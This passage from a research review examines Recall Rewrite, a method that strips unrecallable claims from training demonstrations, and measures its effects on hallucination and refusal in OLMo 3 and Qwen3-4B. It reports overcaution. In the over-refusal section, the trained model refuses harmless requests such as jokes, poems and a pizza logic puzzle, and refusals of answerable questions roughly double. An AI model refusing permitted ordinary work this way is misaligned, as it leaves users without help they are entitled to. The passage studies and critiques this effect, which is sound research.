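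Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the whole human answer and adding a list of the claims the model was unsure about. This preserved helpfulness, but the lists separated false claims from true ones with only 50 to 55 percent balanced accuracy, where 50 is chance. Even the best cut-off on the underlying uncertainty score would have reached only about 62 percent. The score was more useful for selecting training data than for warning readers.

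In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) used two human-written datasets, LIMA and Dolly, alongside synthetic and mixed ones. When they trained all of a model's weights, its errors were often words from training answers on similar subjects. LoRA training on 1,000 examples produced more factual answers than full training on a dataset 326 times as large. Both findings fit the idea that demonstrations should draw on what the model already knows. But the main comparisons used synthetic or mixed data, and the researchers did not test which claims the model already knew, so the findings are only weak evidence about human-written answers.

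### Later stages of training

Most assistants go through further training after imitation, which might correct the problem anyway. Because the developers of OLMo 3 published a version of the model from each training stage, Becker and colleagues could run the same tests on every version. They also trained the OLMo base model on OpenAssistant, with and without Recall Rewrite.

| OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
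|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Official, after preference training | 76.6% | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| OpenAssistant, original answers | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| OpenAssistant, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of true claims on WildHalu, while the official model after reinforcement learning had the highest share on biographies. Preference training caused the largest change. The model began to refuse 200 biographies but made more true claims in total, because it wrote much more about the remaining people. Later training can therefore teach a model to refuse without making its other answers less detailed. Recall Rewrite, by contrast, reduced the number of true claims with both base models.

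Results from the fully trained version of Qwen3-4B suggest the same conclusion. It refused 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 true claims, compared with the Recall Rewrite model's 2,561. Its developers used far more data and several additional training stages, so the comparison does not show how much each difference in training contributed. Becker and colleagues did not put a Recall Rewrite model through later training stages, which might shrink or eliminate its advantage.

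More demonstrations alone were not enough. After Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the much larger Tülu 3 collection, the model refused one of 500 biography requests, and 34.4 percent of its claims were supported.

### The cost in over-refusal

Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, to test whether the new refusals were well placed. Precision, the share of refusals that fell on unanswerable questions, dropped in all three parts of the test, for example from 83.1 to 74.0 percent in the part with false-premise questions. Because each part had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, readers can also calculate from the published scores how often each model refused the answerable ones.

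| Unanswerable questions used | Unanswerable, refused: original answers | Unanswerable, refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable, refused: original answers | Answerable, refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with invented nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled in every part. Not all of these are over-refusals, since a question can have an answer that Qwen3-4B does not know.

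On a test of instruction following, the extra refusals were plainly wrong. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for things such as jokes and poems. The model trained on the original answers refused none of them and followed the instructions on two-thirds of those 30. On the prompts that the Recall Rewrite model did not refuse, the two models did equally well.

This is largely due to the final editing step. GPT-5 mini replaced the answers to "Tell me a funny joke!" and a simple logic puzzle about pizza with refusals, even though no claim in the puzzle answer had failed the test. Of the 302 refusals, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and more than half of those answers contained code. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when no claim has failed, but that would prevent only seven of the 302.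 Requiring a larger share of an answer to fail before allowing a refusal would prevent many more.

### Restoring answers the annotator could not give

Recall Rewrite deletes facts that the annotator knew and the base model can't recall, but it doesn't add facts that the model can recall and the annotator didn't know. If an annotator answers the statin question with "I don't know", there is no factual claim to test, so the answer stays in the training set even if the base model would name HMG-CoA reductase ten times out of ten.

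The result would probably be little better if the annotator bluffed and named the wrong enzyme. The base model's answers would contradict the claim, so GPT-5 mini would delete it. If the claim were the whole answer, the demonstration would become a refusal of a question the model can answer. UNIT-cut has the same limitation because it also starts from the human text and only removes claims.

FLAME and Evidence Rewrite could restore the missing answer, since both discard the human text for factual prompts and let the base model write. However, FLAME doesn't check the result. It would recover the statin enzyme, but it would also produce an invented opening year for the Aldersby footbridge and train the model to repeat it. Evidence Rewrite would probably delete that year, but it would also delete a correct fact that its Wikipedia search failed to confirm, and it can end in a refusal too.

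The human answers shown to the base model as examples could reintroduce the problem. FLAME selects examples from similar prompts, so a question about statins would appear beside other questions about drugs. If annotators had refused to answer several of those, the base model might refuse too.

None of these experiments tested whether any method recovers answers that annotators withheld, and OpenAssistant probably contains too few refusals for such a test. Existing labels would not identify the relevant cases. *Cannot or Should Not?* has a category for refusals caused by facts missing from a model's training data, such as an obscure detail in a national archive. But GPT-4o proposed each label from the text and a person checked it, and neither step involved putting the question to the model itself. A refusal to answer a question about statins could therefore get this label even if the model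 knows the enzyme involved.

A developer could instead run the test in the other direction, on every "I don't know" in a dataset. The base model would answer each of these questions several times, and if it gave a consistent answer that a reliable source confirmed, the developer would replace the refusal with that answer. Recall Rewrite and Evidence Rewrite already include most of the necessary steps. Running Recall Rewrite on all 3,468 OpenAssistant examples cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, and testing only the refusals would involve far fewer questions.
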